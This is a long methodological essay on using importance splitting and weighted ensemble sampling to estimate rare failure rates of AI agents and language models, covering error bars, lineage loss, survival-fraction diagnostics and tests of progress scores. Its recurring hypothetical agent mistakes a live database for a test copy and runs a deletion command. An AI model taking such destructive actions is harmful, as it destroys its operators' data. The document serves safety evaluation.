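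Their remedy is to group trajectories by their ancestors a fixed number of rounds ago. This introduces a bias that shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds traced back, provided that the influence of the system's earlier states fades. It fades quickly in Lee and Whiteley's 100-observation problem, where nearly all the variance in the estimate of the final hidden state comes from the last four steps.

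Choosing how far back to trace is delicate. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (Mastrototaro and Olsson, 2022) lets the algorithm choose by monitoring how depleted the sets of ancestors are, so the user has nothing to tune. *Variance Estimation for Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (Janati El Idrissi, Le Corff and Petetin, 2022) replaces the recorded family tree with the probability that each earlier particle produced each later one. This gives more stable estimates, but the computation per step grows with the cube of N, or with the square of N in a faster version.

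None of these methods seems a good fit for AI agents. They assume that early steps stop affecting later ones, but an agent's context usually holds the whole record of what it has done. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy at step 3 may act on that belief at step 40, and an error bar based on recent ancestors would leave out step 3. The method of Janati El Idrissi and colleagues also needs alternative parents to consider, and there are none if the state of a trajectory includes its full history, because no other trajectory could have produced it.

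The failure probability is a product over all the levels, so the uncertainty from an early level doesn't fade as the run goes on. In the 100-observation problem, the corresponding product has a variance of 295/N, which comes from the whole sequence. For a splitting run, it is more useful to repeat the ancestor count from several levels, finding how many trajectories at level one have descendants at the end, how many at level two do, and so on. A sudden drop between two of these counts shows where the run lost its diversity. Lee and Whiteley use a formal version, which estimates each step's contribution to the variance, to decide where extra particles would help most. For a sequence with one outlying observation, reallocating particles this way reduced the variance about 40-fold.

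### Does the error bar work with adaptive levels?

Lee and Whiteley assume in their proof that the rules for weighting and moving particles are fixed in advance. Du and Guyader (2019), in *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended the result to algorithms that tune these rules during the run. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the same estimator still converges to the right value as N grows.

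Adaptive splitting doesn't meet these conditions. A trajectory's weight jumps from zero to one when it passes a level, so a tiny shift in the level can change which trajectories survive. Du and Guyader expect the estimator to work for adaptive splitting too, but say a proof would need different assumptions and a separate analysis. Even with fixed levels, splitting falls slightly outside the original theorem, which requires every weight to be positive.

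The formula for V assumes that the code picks each new trajectory's parent independently at random. If the code instead gives every survivor the same number of copies, fewer families die out by chance, and V is somewhat off. The formula also assumes that each round redraws the whole population, so it would be a serious mistake to set n to the number of rounds in a run that replaces one trajectory at a time. With 100 trajectories, such a run needs about 1,375 rounds to reach a probability of one in a million, and the correction factor would be about a million. For these runs, it is safer to compare the ancestor count with the baseline and take the error bar from independent repetitions.

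Repetitions can also measure a larger relative variance for a single run, up to R with R independent runs, compared with 1 for V. However, sometimes the budget allows only one run, and then V is much better than no error bar.

### Lineage loss in language models

In 2026, several groups measured lineage loss in language models. They were using an algorithm closely related to splitting to try to solve mathematics and programming problems, not to estimate failure rates. The program keeps several partial answers, gives each a weight (based, for example, on the model's confidence in what it has written so far), and from time to time copies the answers with high weights and drops those with low weights. Methods such as *Power-SMC* (2026) decide when to copy based on the effective sample size of the weights.

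The effective sample size is a poor guide to how many ancestors survive. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models that fill in the words of a text in parallel instead of from left to right. With four partial answers and a model called LLaDA-1.5, the final effective sample size was between 2.65 and 3.52, depending on the benchmark. The paper takes this as a sign that the population had not collapsed to one dominant answer. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran the same method with 16 partial answers and counted the surviving ancestors. With LLaDA-1.5, only about three of the 16 survived on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. With another model, Dream-7B, the number of survivors was between one and two on all four benchmarks.

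They also prove how much loss of ancestors the effective sample size can fail to show when all copies get equal weight, as in splitting. If 16 equally good answers come from different ancestors, and 16 copies are drawn from them at random with replacement, only 10.3 ancestors survive on average. One round of copying can eliminate about a third of the lineages while the effective sample size stays at 16.

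To preserve lineages, they use a copying rule called Chopthin, which lets the copies keep unequal weights as long as the largest is no more than about six times the smallest. Before copying, they also apply a floor that stops any weight from falling too far below the largest. The table shows the average number of surviving ancestors out of 16.

| Benchmark | LLaDA-1.5, standard copying | LLaDA-1.5, Chopthin and floor | Dream-7B, standard copying | Dream-7B, Chopthin and floor |
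|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| HumanEval | 3.0 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| MBPP | 10.4 | 13.5 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The programs wrote each answer in eight blocks and could copy only at the end of a block. Even copying at random after all eight would leave between three and four ancestors. Dream-7B ended with fewer than two, so chance alone can't explain the loss. The weights must have concentrated on one or two families.

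Keeping more lineages helped solve problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16 rose in all twelve combinations of model, weighting and benchmark that Ahmadi and colleagues tested, including from 49% to 75% for Dream-7B on HumanEval. An earlier paper on models that write from left to right, *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), found an increase in 13 of 15 settings. But a higher ancestor count doesn't always help. Drawing the copies more evenly raised the count on GSM8K from 5.2 to 6.2, while the share of problems with a correct answer stayed at 90.8%.

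Using the whole method to estimate failure rates would be risky. Solving a mathematics problem takes only one correct answer in the population, even if its weight is wrong, but estimating a failure rate depends on correct weights. Chopthin preserves the weights on average, but the floor deliberately raises the low ones, which would bias the estimate without a further correction.

*Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that the lowest effective sample size during a run, divided by N, strongly predicts wrong answers. This result seems to favour the effective sample size, but it is compatible with the proof by Ahmadi and colleagues. The effective sample size is uninformative just after copying, when all the weights are equal. Just before copying, a low value means that a few partial answers hold most of the weight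 and that many lineages are about to disappear.

No comparable test seems to exist for the failure rates of agents, but the same calculation is simple to apply to splitting. Before copying, the trajectories that reached the level have weight one and the rest have weight zero, so the effective sample size equals the number of survivors. Its lowest value divided by N is the run's lowest survival fraction.

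## What do uneven survival fractions between levels reveal?

Every run with fixed levels produces survival fractions, so checking them takes no extra work. One very low fraction can ruin an estimate. It may also mean that the score has stopped working at that point, but it can have other causes, and some bad scores produce perfectly even fractions.

### The price of a low fraction

When all trajectories at a level have equal prospects, as they nearly do under the ideal score, the rough formula from the earlier examples gives the relative variance of the estimate. With N trajectories per stage and a survival fraction of p_k at stage k, it is the sum, over all stages, of

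(1 − p_k)/(N p_k).

In *Rare Event Simulation*, Lagnoux derives the variance for a variant of splitting in which each survivor gets a fixed number of copies. The formula is exact if that number is 1/p_k. With a worse score, the true variance is usually higher.

For a given number of levels, the sum is smallest when all the fractions are equal. Their product has to equal the probability of failure, so if one fraction is lower, another must be higher. If two fractions of 0.1 become 0.05 and 0.2, the lower one adds 10/N to the variance and the higher one removes only 5/N. The table shows three ways to reach a probability of one in a million in six stages.

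| Survival fractions | Relative variance | Relative error with N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six of 0.1 | 54/N | 23% |
| Three of 0.05 and three of 0.2 | 69/N | 26% |
| Five of 0.25 and one of about 0.001 | 991/N | 100% |

Fractions that differ by a factor of four do little harm. In the last row, the single low fraction contributes 976 of the 991. On average, only one of the 1,000 trajectories gets through that stage, and in about 36% of runs none does and the run goes extinct.

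The best number of levels depends on how much computation a trajectory takes. If every partial trajectory takes the same amount, Lagnoux finds that the best survival fraction is about 0.2, which means nine stages for a one-in-a-million event. (The same calculation without the "1 −" in the formula gives L'Ecuyer and colleagues' figure of 0.135.) The exact number of stages matters little. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 29,500 partial trajectories in total with nine stages, 32,400 with six and 39,800 with twenty, but 89,100 with three. If the computation for an attempt rises in inverse proportion to its chance of success, the best fraction is about one half. This could apply to an agent that keeps trying for a long time before it gives up.

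Some programs give each survivor a fixed number of copies, so uneven survival fractions make the population grow or shrink. With ten copies each, a fraction of 0.2 doubles the number of trajectories at every level, and a fraction of 0.05 halves it. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues prove that this version is most efficient when, on average, one copy of each survivor reaches the next level. They stress that their results describe ideal conditions. Their simplest case assumes that the chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend on the past, and a bad score violates this assumption.

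### Levels too far apart, or a score that stops working?

Evaluators of agents will often want meaningful levels, such as finding a password or logging in, and there is no reason to expect these to be evenly spaced. López (2026) argues in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* that meaningful levels with moderate fractions may be preferable to the lowest possible variance, because each fraction then shows how vulnerable the system is at that stage. A low fraction may simply mean that the agent is robust at that stage.

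Uneven survival fractions make the estimate worse, and the remedy depends on the cause. Either two levels are too far apart, or the score doesn't track progress between them. Adding levels between those two shows which is the cause.

In the run with one fraction of about 0.001, suppose that stage goes from logging in to the live system to executing a deletion command. If the score also registers opening the database console and typing a destructive command, these can serve as two extra levels. In the best case, they split the 0.001 into three fractions of about 0.1. The relative variance then falls from 991/N to about 42/N, with eight stages to run instead of six. The test can start from the checkpoints saved just below the gap. The final estimate should come from fresh runs, because levels chosen after looking at a run's successes may be tailored to them.

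The test can also fail, which points to the score:

- There may be nowhere to put a new level. Yang and colleagues note that people often define an agent's failure only as a yes-or-no event, such as whether it deleted important data. Used as a score, such a definition has no values between zero and one.
- Trajectories may pass the new levels easily and then nearly all stop before the old one, giving fractions of, say, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The score rises in the gap without the failure coming any closer.
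- The new fractions may vary wildly between runs. With 1,000 trajectories and a true fraction of 0.1, chance alone keeps about 95% of the measured fractions between 0.08 and 0.12. If independent runs give 0.03, 0.25 and 0.08, the outcome depends on something about the survivors that the score leaves out.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) gives an example of such missing information. A system has a backup power supply and a mains connection, and it fails only if the backup goes down before the mains. Each part breaks after a random time within a fixed range. The shortest way to failure requires the backup to break twice, nearly as early as it can, while the mains lasts nearly as long as it can. A score based only on which parts are working gives the same value to every state in which both are up, even though the timers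 already make failure likely in some of them. Adding levels cannot separate these states, so Dengler and colleagues build the timers into the score. For an agent, the missing information might be which server it believes it is working on.

The test also wrongly casts doubt on the score when a step really is sudden. For example, if an agent at a confirmation prompt types "yes" one time in a thousand, even the ideal score jumps from 0.001 to 1. Reading a few of the trajectories that stopped there should show whether the step is sudden. If it is, more attempts at that stage help.

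López and Azarbahram automate this. Their algorithm keeps starting trajectories at each level until a target number, S, have reached the next one or the budget runs out. Each stage's relative variance is then about (1 − p_k)/S, so a hard stage no longer dominates the error. The sign of trouble is instead a large number of attempts. The estimate is biased upward because the algorithm always stops just after a success. This relative bias is also about (1 − p_k)/S per stage. With six fractions of 0.1, it compounds to about 30% if the target is 20 successes and 5.5% if it is 100.

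### Adaptive levels hide the signal

In adaptive splitting the fractions are equal by design, so a table of them contains no information about the score.

Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved for a version of the algorithm that, as the number of trajectories grows, estimates from adaptive levels become as precise as those from optimally placed fixed levels. But those levels are optimal only for the score in use, which may still be a bad one.

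*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses adaptive levels to estimate how often random prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. Each completed level multiplies the estimate by the same preset fraction, and only the last factor, the share of samples in the target event, can vary. With a preset fraction of 0.1, a run that completed three levels and ended with 40 of 100 samples in the target would give an estimate of 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.0004. The researchers vary the prompts and look at single answers, so they don't test how adaptive levels behave on an agent's trajectories.

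In an adaptive run, the unevenness appears in the levels themselves. An algorithm that replaces one of 100 trajectories per round takes about 230 rounds to lower the estimate by a factor of ten. Suppose the level rises from 0.20 to 0.60 in the first 230 rounds, but only from 0.60 to 0.62 in the next 460. Those 460 rounds lower the estimate by a factor of 100 while the level barely rises. Such a stall is the adaptive counterpart of a low survival fraction. A sudden leap in the level suggests that the score has few usable values in between.

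However, the units of a score are arbitrary. The algorithm uses only the ranking of the trajectories, so stretching the scale between 0.60 and 0.62 would make the stall disappear without changing the run. A stall is therefore a reason to compare trajectories from its beginning with those from its end. If the later ones are not recognisably closer to the failure, the score is probably ranking noise.

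### Tied scores and the final share

Ties are another warning. If the score counts milestones and 90 of 100 trajectories reach none, those 90 tie for last place and the algorithm has to replace them all at once. The survival fraction in that round is then 0.1 instead of the planned 0.99. With such a coarse score, adaptive splitting turns back into splitting with fixed levels, so its survival fractions become informative again.

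Ties also occur with a finely graded score, as Bréhier and colleagues explain. A copy branches off at the first step where its original rose above the current level. If that step was the original's highest point and the copy never gets higher, the two have the same maximum. Many such ties mean that trajectories tend to peak where they branch and then fall back. If all trajectories tie, none are left to copy and the run goes extinct.

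Code that handles ties wrongly makes the estimate too low. Bréhier and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional problem with a true probability of 1.2 in ten billion, using 100 trajectories and a large time step chosen to make the effect visible. A program that always replaced exactly one trajectory, even when several tied for last, gave an average estimate 86 times too low. A second faulty program, which also allowed copies to branch from a point exactly at the current level, gave about half the true value. An agent's steps are large by nature, so its evaluators should expect many ties.

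The last number to check is the share of the final trajectories that failed. A trajectory can reach the top level of the score without failing, for example if a model that rates the agent's actions gives the highest danger rating to something harmless, so the estimate must be multiplied by this share. In one run of 20 trajectories in the two-channel landscape, all 20 passed the top level but only six reached the right-hand well, so the share was 0.3. Leaving it out would have made the estimate more than three times too high. A low final share means that the score is unreliable near the end, and it adds to the variance as any other low fraction does.

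### The better score looked worse

That run used the distance score, which was much better than the horizontal score, the other one that Bréhier and colleagues compared in most detail. But the distance score left more runs extinct at all three temperatures. The right-hand columns of the table show how precisely each score estimated the probability of crossing by the upper channel, the more important of the two channels.

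| Temperature | Non-zero runs, distance score | Non-zero runs, horizontal score | Width of 95% interval, distance score | Width of 95% interval, horizontal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest | 81% | 99% | 0.044 in a billion | 3.5 in a billion |
| Middle | 72% | 97% | 0.0075 in a billion | 0.77 in a billion |
| Coldest | 62% | 92% | 0.0018 in a billion | 0.070 in a billion |

Someone who chose the score with fewer extinct runs would have chosen the horizontal score every time and measured the main channel 39 to 103 times less precisely.

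The extinct runs have a harmless explanation. Particles get trapped in the upper channel's shallow well, where the distance score is about 1.83, just below the top level of 1.9. Their copies often drift back to the start without exceeding the original's score, which produces ties and eventually extinction. The horizontal score is about zero in that well, far below its top level of 0.9. It had fewer extinct runs, partly because its runs mostly avoided this difficult route.

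Extinct runs still have to count as zeros in the mean. At the coldest setting, dropping them would have made the distance score's estimate about 60% too high. The zeros also rule out averaging the logarithms of the estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes the same problem in comparing estimators, where the squared error of the logarithm is undefined for an estimate of zero, and proposes an error measure that stays finite. Bréhier and colleagues mention unbiased variants of the algorithm that cannot go extinct, but an evaluator who uses them loses the warning that extinction gives.

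Survival fractions, stalls and extinct runs therefore measure how efficiently a run reaches the failure by the routes it has found. They help in placing levels and deciding where to run more trajectories, but using them to compare two scores can put the worse one first. Similar fractions at every level don't show that a score is adequate either, since the runs that missed the hidden route in the constructed example had fractions near 0.10 throughout. There is even less evidence for agents, as nobody seems to have published survival fractions or extinction rates for a multi-step agent under two different scores.

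## Do trajectories at the same level have the same chance of failing?

Under the ideal score, all checkpoints at one level have the same chance of reaching the next. The most direct test of a score is to start equal numbers of continuations from several checkpoints at the same level and compare how many succeed. If the score is ideal, the success counts should differ only by luck, and it is easy to calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

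### Running the test

The test takes four steps:

1. Pick n checkpoints at random from one level.
2. Start k continuations from each, with fresh randomness, and let each one run until it reaches the next level or ends.
3. Count the successes of each checkpoint, x_j, and the overall share of successes, p.
4. Add up (x_j − kp)² / (kp(1 − p)) over all the checkpoints.

The sum is the chi-square statistic. It averages about n − 1 if all the checkpoints have the same chance of failing, because each count then follows a binomial distribution.

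Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints with 50 continuations each, and the true chance of success is 55% from two of the checkpoints and 5% from the other eighteen. Typical success counts would be 28 and 27 for the first two, three for nine of the others and two for the remaining nine. That makes 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, so the survival fraction is 0.10, which looks normal. But the chi-square is about 250, and if all the checkpoints had the same chance of success, it would exceed 30 only 5% of the time. Two checkpoints produce 55 of the 100 trajectories that reach the next level.

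The limit of 30 comes from an approximation that works when the expected number of successes at each checkpoint is about five or more, which is barely the case here. When the expected number is lower, shuffling the outcomes is safer. A program pools the 1,000 outcomes, randomly reassigns them to the checkpoints a few thousand times, and records how often the shuffled chi-square is at least as large as the real one. If an evaluator tests four levels at the 5% limit, even a perfect progress score will fail at least one test about 19% of the time.

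It is better to take the 20 checkpoints from different ancestors. If they all descend from one ancestor and share most of their history, they may well have similar prospects, and the test will pass without having compared a wide range of trajectories. The checkpoints should also have nearly the same score, because a trajectory that jumped well past the level can have better prospects even under the ideal score.

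The rule that Garvels and colleagues derived requires equal chances of reaching every later level, including the last, not just the next one. Two kinds of checkpoint could both reach the next level 10% of the time, after which one kind nearly always fails and the other almost never does. Running the continuations all the way to failure would expose the difference, but fewer would get that far, leaving fewer to count. A sensible compromise is to test against the next level and the one after it.

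### How much do unequal chances matter?

A large chi-square shows that the chances differ, but not how much this harms the estimate. For that we need U, the variance of the success chance among the checkpoints at a level. In the example, U is about 0.0225, which means a standard deviation of 0.15 around a mean of 0.10.

Garvels and colleagues give the variance of a survival fraction measured from n checkpoints with k copies each. Divided by p², it is

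(1 − p)/(nkp) + (U/p²)(1 − 1/k)/n.

The first term is the rough formula from the earlier sections, and the second is the amount added by unequal chances. In the example, the first term is 0.009 and the second is 0.110. The rough formula alone gives a relative error of 9.5% for this stage, but the true figure is about 35%.

Running more continuations from the same checkpoints hardly reduces the error. Using 500 from each instead of 50 takes ten times the computation and only lowers the error to about 34%. Spreading the original 1,000 continuations over 200 checkpoints, five from each, lowers it to about 13%.

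### Landscape variance

Physicists have measured U for years in forward flux sampling, a relative of splitting that chemists and physicists use to estimate how often a system makes a rare transition, such as the flipping of a genetic switch. Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde (2006), in *Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events*, called U the landscape variance. Garvels and colleagues trace the idea further back, to work on RESTART, a form of splitting used for telecommunication networks.

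The obvious way to measure U is to start a huge number of continuations from each checkpoint, so that luck averages out. Allen and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary, because the contribution of luck is known and can simply be subtracted. If V is the variance of the success counts among checkpoints, then

U = (V/k − p(1 − p))/(k − 1).

For the 20 checkpoints above, V is 59.5, which gives a U of about 0.022. Two or three continuations per checkpoint can be enough if there are many checkpoints. Allen and colleagues used 10,000 checkpoints at the first level of their test problem, and the formula was accurate with a few continuations from each.

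That problem involved a particle moving between two stable points in a plane, with its horizontal position as the score. At the first level, the average chance of reaching the next one was 0.114 and U was 0.0035, so the standard deviation was about half the average. At the last level, the standard deviation was less than 1% of the average. Allen and colleagues judged these values too small to have important effects, and their formula with U included predicted the actual variance very well.

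However, this harmless score would probably fail the chi-square test. With 20 checkpoints and 50 continuations each, its first level would give a chi-square of about 51 on average, above the same limit of 30. No practical score is ideal, so all of them will fail with enough continuations. U/p² is more useful, and is 0.27 for this score and 2.25 for the invented example. Dividing it by the number of checkpoints gives roughly what the level adds to the relative variance.

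*Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009), a review of the method, reports that the variants that branch into many copies are insensitive to the landscape variance after the first level, while a variant that keeps one successful continuation at a time is sensitive to it at every level. Allen and colleagues derived this for very many continuations per checkpoint. A later review, *Studying Rare Events using Forward-Flux Sampling* (2019), therefore stresses good sampling of the starting region and the early levels. In the particle problem, the first level accounts for about three quarters of the sum of U/p² over all seven levels.

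This result assumes that success at one level is unrelated to success at the next. That is doubtful for agents, because an early misunderstanding can affect much later steps. Allen and colleagues expected this assumption to be the main limitation of their formulas. For two harder problems, a genetic switch and a polymer passing through a pore, the predicted amount of computation and variance could be wrong by a factor of about ten.

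### The free version

A splitting run already starts several continuations from each checkpoint, so its branches can serve as the test. This only requires recording which checkpoint each copy came from and counting the successes for each checkpoint.

In the maintenance example, 50 trajectories logged in to the live system. Each got 20 copies, and 25 of the 1,000 copies went on to write a deletion command. Suppose that two of the 50 trajectories were halfway through a clean-up script with the wrong path in it, and that their families produced eight successes each, while nine other families produced one each. The chi-square is then about 255, against a limit of 66. If all 50 trajectories had the same chance of failing, fewer than one run in ten would contain a family with four or more successes.

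The free test also detects the hidden route in the constructed example if the run has entered it. Of the 11 families at the first level, one is on the hidden route, and all nine of its copies reach the second level. Only about nine of the 90 copies from the other ten families do. The chi-square is about 45, above the limit of 18. Runs that never enter the route pass the test because their checkpoints all have equal chances.

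The test is much weaker when each checkpoint has few continuations. With the same 20 checkpoints as before, two good and eighteen poor, the average chi-square falls from more than 250 with 50 continuations each to about 64 with ten, 39 with five and 24 with two, which is below the limit of 30. With one continuation each, the test is impossible, because a single success or failure can't show how chances differ between checkpoints. Adaptive splitting that replaces one trajectory at a time comes close to this, since most trajectories at a given level have only one continuation. Testing such runs requires extra continuations from saved checkpoints.

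Having many checkpoints can make up for small families. Suppose there are 500 checkpoints with two continuations each, and 10% of the checkpoints have a success chance of 55% while the rest have 5%. Both continuations would succeed at about 16 checkpoints, compared with about five if every checkpoint had the average chance of 10%. A larger sample is also more likely to include unusual checkpoints. If 1% of the checkpoints at a level are dangerous, a sample of 20 contains at least one only 18% of the time, whereas a sample of 500 almost always does.

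When the test fails, the evaluator can read the records of the most and least successful checkpoints, look for a feature that separates the two groups, add it to the score, and repeat the test. Nobody seems to have published results of this test on a multi-step agent, although a splitting run already saves all the data the test needs.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

The closest work on language models uses weighted ensemble sampling, a relative of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 for simulating how proteins bind. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied it to text. The program writes N texts in parallel, each starting with a weight of 1/N, and pauses at fixed points to do the following:

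1. It sorts the unfinished texts into bins, using a score or some other feature.
2. It gives each occupied bin about the same number of places.
3. It fills a bin's places by drawing from the texts in it, with probabilities proportional to their weights.
4. It divides the bin's total weight equally among the texts drawn.

The method makes many copies of the texts in a bin that has few, and removes some from a crowded bin. Unlike splitting, it does not discard everything below a level, because each occupied bin keeps its weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the texts that show the failure. As in splitting, this estimate is right on average however the texts are sorted.

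A bin plays the part of a level, and the variance depends on how similar the texts within it are. Liu and colleagues prove that, for large N, the variance of the estimate is about 1/N times a sum. The sum has a starting term that the sorting can't change, plus one term for each pause:

C_k = Σ (π²/α) × H, summed over the bins at pause k.

Here π is the probability that an ordinary text falls in the bin, and α is the share of the N places that the bin receives. H measures how much the chance of failure, evaluated at the following pause, varies among texts that start from this bin. It has two parts:

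- The texts may already differ in their chance of failure when the program puts them in the same bin. This is the counterpart of the same-level test, and it would vanish if every bin held only texts with equal chances.
- Their chances change as the model writes the next few words. This part remains even under the ideal score.

A lower C_k is therefore better, but no particular value marks a score as adequate. C_k is a way to compare scores on the same task.

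The formula also shows when a more detailed score is worth having. With equal places per bin, doubling the number of bins reduces C_k only if the sum of π² × H falls by more than half. Splitting a single bin into parts with 90% and 10% of the probability raises C_k by 64% if the chances of failing vary as much within each part as they did in the whole bin. Adding a feature that doesn't separate dangerous texts from harmless ones makes the estimate worse.

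### Estimating C_k from the run

C_k depends on unknown chances of failure, but Liu and colleagues estimate it without any sampling beyond the run. For each text at the following pause, the program adds up the weights of the text's final descendants that failed and divides the sum by the text's own weight. On average, this gives the text's true chance of failure. Liu and colleagues then use the variance of these values within a bin in place of H.

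The estimate of C_k can be too low or too high, and it tends to be too high when texts have few descendants. Suppose every text in a bin has a 1% chance of failure and a single descendant of the same weight. Each text's estimated chance is then either 0% or 100%, so the estimated variance is about 0.01, although the true variance is zero. Allen and colleagues subtract this sampling noise in their formula for U, but the estimate of C_k has no such correction.

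The opposite error is more dangerous. If no text in the run fails, every value is zero and so is C_k, which makes the score look perfect even if it never guides a run to the failure.

### The toxic-story experiment

Liu and colleagues tested several scores on a small model that writes children's stories. The prompt describes a girl who finds a huge cabinet in the living room and tries to open it. The model adds 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and the rare event is a toxic rating from a separate classifier. Each run had 14,336 texts and paused every four tokens. The reference estimate, from 1,048,576 texts sampled without copying, was a probability of 1.24 in 100,000.

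One score was the classifier's rating of how toxic the unfinished text already was, which may be a poor predictor of how toxic the finished text will be, especially in the first few words. The hybrid scores grouped texts by the story model's internal activations for the first eight tokens, then switched to the classifier's rating. A random score served as a control.

| Score | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Error of the mean | Runs returning zero | Final texts that were toxic | Reported effective sample size |
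|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 49.7% | 5.9% | 97.3% | 751 |
| Hybrid, layer 4, all tokens | 1.29 | 2.00 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 76.7% | 752 |
| Hybrid, layer 3 and final layer, latest token | 1.25 | 2.07 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 53.8% | 751 |
| Hybrid, layer 3, latest token | 1.19 | 2.93 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 54.0% | 764 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 72.8% | 91.2% | 0.1% | 4,085 |

The errors of the means are weak evidence. The paper's plus-minus figures must be standard deviations between runs, because they reproduce its reported gains over plain sampling. With 40 runs, the classifier-only mean therefore has a standard error of about 0.76 per 100,000, and it lies only 0.62 above the reference. The reference rests on about 13 toxic texts, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000, which is too wide to establish that one hybrid is off by 1% and another by 4%.

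The difference in spread is firmer evidence. The variance between runs was almost six times as large with the classifier alone as with the best hybrid. This comparison still needs some caution, because a few large estimates can dominate a standard deviation, and the table shows only some of the hybrids that Liu and colleagues tried.

The other columns would have misled anyone who used them to choose a score. The classifier-only score filled its final population with toxic texts and had practically the same effective sample size as the hybrids, but its estimates were much less consistent. The random score had by far the highest effective sample size, although about nine in ten of its runs found no toxic texts. The paper defines effective sample size as the effective number of toxic texts, but the reported figure can't be that number, because it is far larger than the number of toxic texts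 in the random score's runs.

The random score also shows apparent bias. The percentages of runs that estimated zero fit a total of 34 runs better than the stated 40. If there were 34, only three found a toxic text, and those three must have averaged about 24 per 100,000, some twenty times the reference, to produce the overall mean.

C_k ranked the informed scores correctly, with much smaller values for the hybrids than for the classifier alone at most pauses. But in the same comparison, the random score had a C_k of zero, the best possible value. C_k is therefore only useful for comparing scores whose runs regularly find the failure.

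Even the best hybrid was not very precise, with a standard deviation about 1.6 times the reference probability. It needed a little under half as many texts as plain sampling for the same accuracy. Because the estimate can't go below zero and its standard deviation is larger than its mean, its distribution is far from the bell curve that the theory predicts for large N. An error bar based on that curve would be unreliable for a single run.

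Liu and colleagues also tested larger models on requests for harmful content, with 1,024 answers per run and five runs per method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the hybrid's mean was closer to the reference than the classifier-only mean in all three categories they highlight, but these events were much more common. For disinformation, the reference was 2.59%. The hybrid's estimates varied by 0.52 percentage points, if the plus-minus figures are again standard deviations, while plain sampling of 1,024 answers would vary by about 0.50. The hybrid had a clear advantage over plain sampling only in the rarest category, illegal goods, where the reference was 0.25%. Its estimates there varied by 0.07 percentage points, while those from plain sampling would vary by about 0.16.

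## What does it mean when two scores or two sets of levels disagree?

An evaluator can estimate the same failure rate with two different scores or sets of levels and compare the results. Splitting is right on average under either setting, so a real disagreement means at least one of them has had too few runs. Agreement proves much less, because both settings can miss the same route to failure.

Both outcomes are likely in the constructed example, where the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy. Suppose the evaluator makes ten runs under each of two scores, with 100 trajectories per run, and neither score registers anything before the agent makes its mistake. In about 46% of such comparisons, only one set of runs finds the hidden route, and the two means differ by a factor of at least eleven. In about 14%, both sets miss the route, and both means are one-eleventh of the true value.

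In the two-channel experiment of Bréhier and colleagues, false agreement arose by accident. The table shows the mean estimates after removing the 1,000 largest of six million, which is roughly what someone with a few thousand runs would see.

| Temperature | Distance score | Closeness score | Horizontal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmest | 1.5 in a billion | 0.42 in a billion | 0.48 in a billion |
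| Middle | 0.27 in a billion | 0.064 in a billion | 0.072 in a billion |
| Coldest | 0.048 in a billion | 0.0091 in a billion | 0.010 in a billion |

The estimates from the closeness and horizontal scores agree to within about 15% at every temperature, but both are 3.5 to 7 times lower than the full mean under the distance score, which is the most reliable figure available. Going with the majority of the three scores would therefore have given the wrong answer each time.

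### The overlap rule

Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with different scores, different numbers of trajectories and different numbers replaced per round. The evaluator should make at least enough independent runs for the 95% intervals to overlap. At the three main temperatures of the two-channel problem, the intervals eventually overlapped, but colder temperatures required more runs. At a fourth, much colder setting, six million runs per score were not enough. Extrapolating from the other three temperatures puts the probability there at about 4 in 100 trillion.

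They took the lack of overlap as a reason to keep running. With an agent, the budget will usually run out before the estimates agree, and then it is honest to report both.

The rule assumes that both estimators are right on average. In *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities*, Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) require only that the score place every failure above the top level. If a judge model rates some database deletions as harmless, the algorithm may discard those trajectories, and more runs won't correct the estimate. The simplest safeguard is to give a trajectory the maximum score as soon as the failure happens. Faulty code can also cause a disagreement that more runs won't remove.

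Testing a second score requires separate runs, started from the beginning. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2023), in *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting*, study a method that keeps improving its score during the run. They point out that a new score generally breaks the nesting of the levels, since a state above the new level may lie below the old one. The run may therefore have already discarded trajectories that would have been kept under the new score. Their simple remedy is to start a new run after every change. Another, which takes less computation, is to return to an earlier population that still contains what is needed for the new score.

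### What each change tests

Moving the levels while keeping the same score tests only the placement of the levels. This test is useful because, as Dengler and colleagues note, the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the levels. If two placements give different estimates, one of them probably has a stage that too few trajectories survive. But both placements rank the trajectories the same way. In the constructed example, an evaluator who used only the first, third and fifth steps as levels would still miss the hidden route in 90% of runs.

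Adaptive splitting uses only the ranking that a score produces, so rescaling the score, for example by squaring a danger rating, tests nothing. Replacing more trajectories per round makes the levels coarser, which is a useful test of the code but doesn't affect the ranking either.

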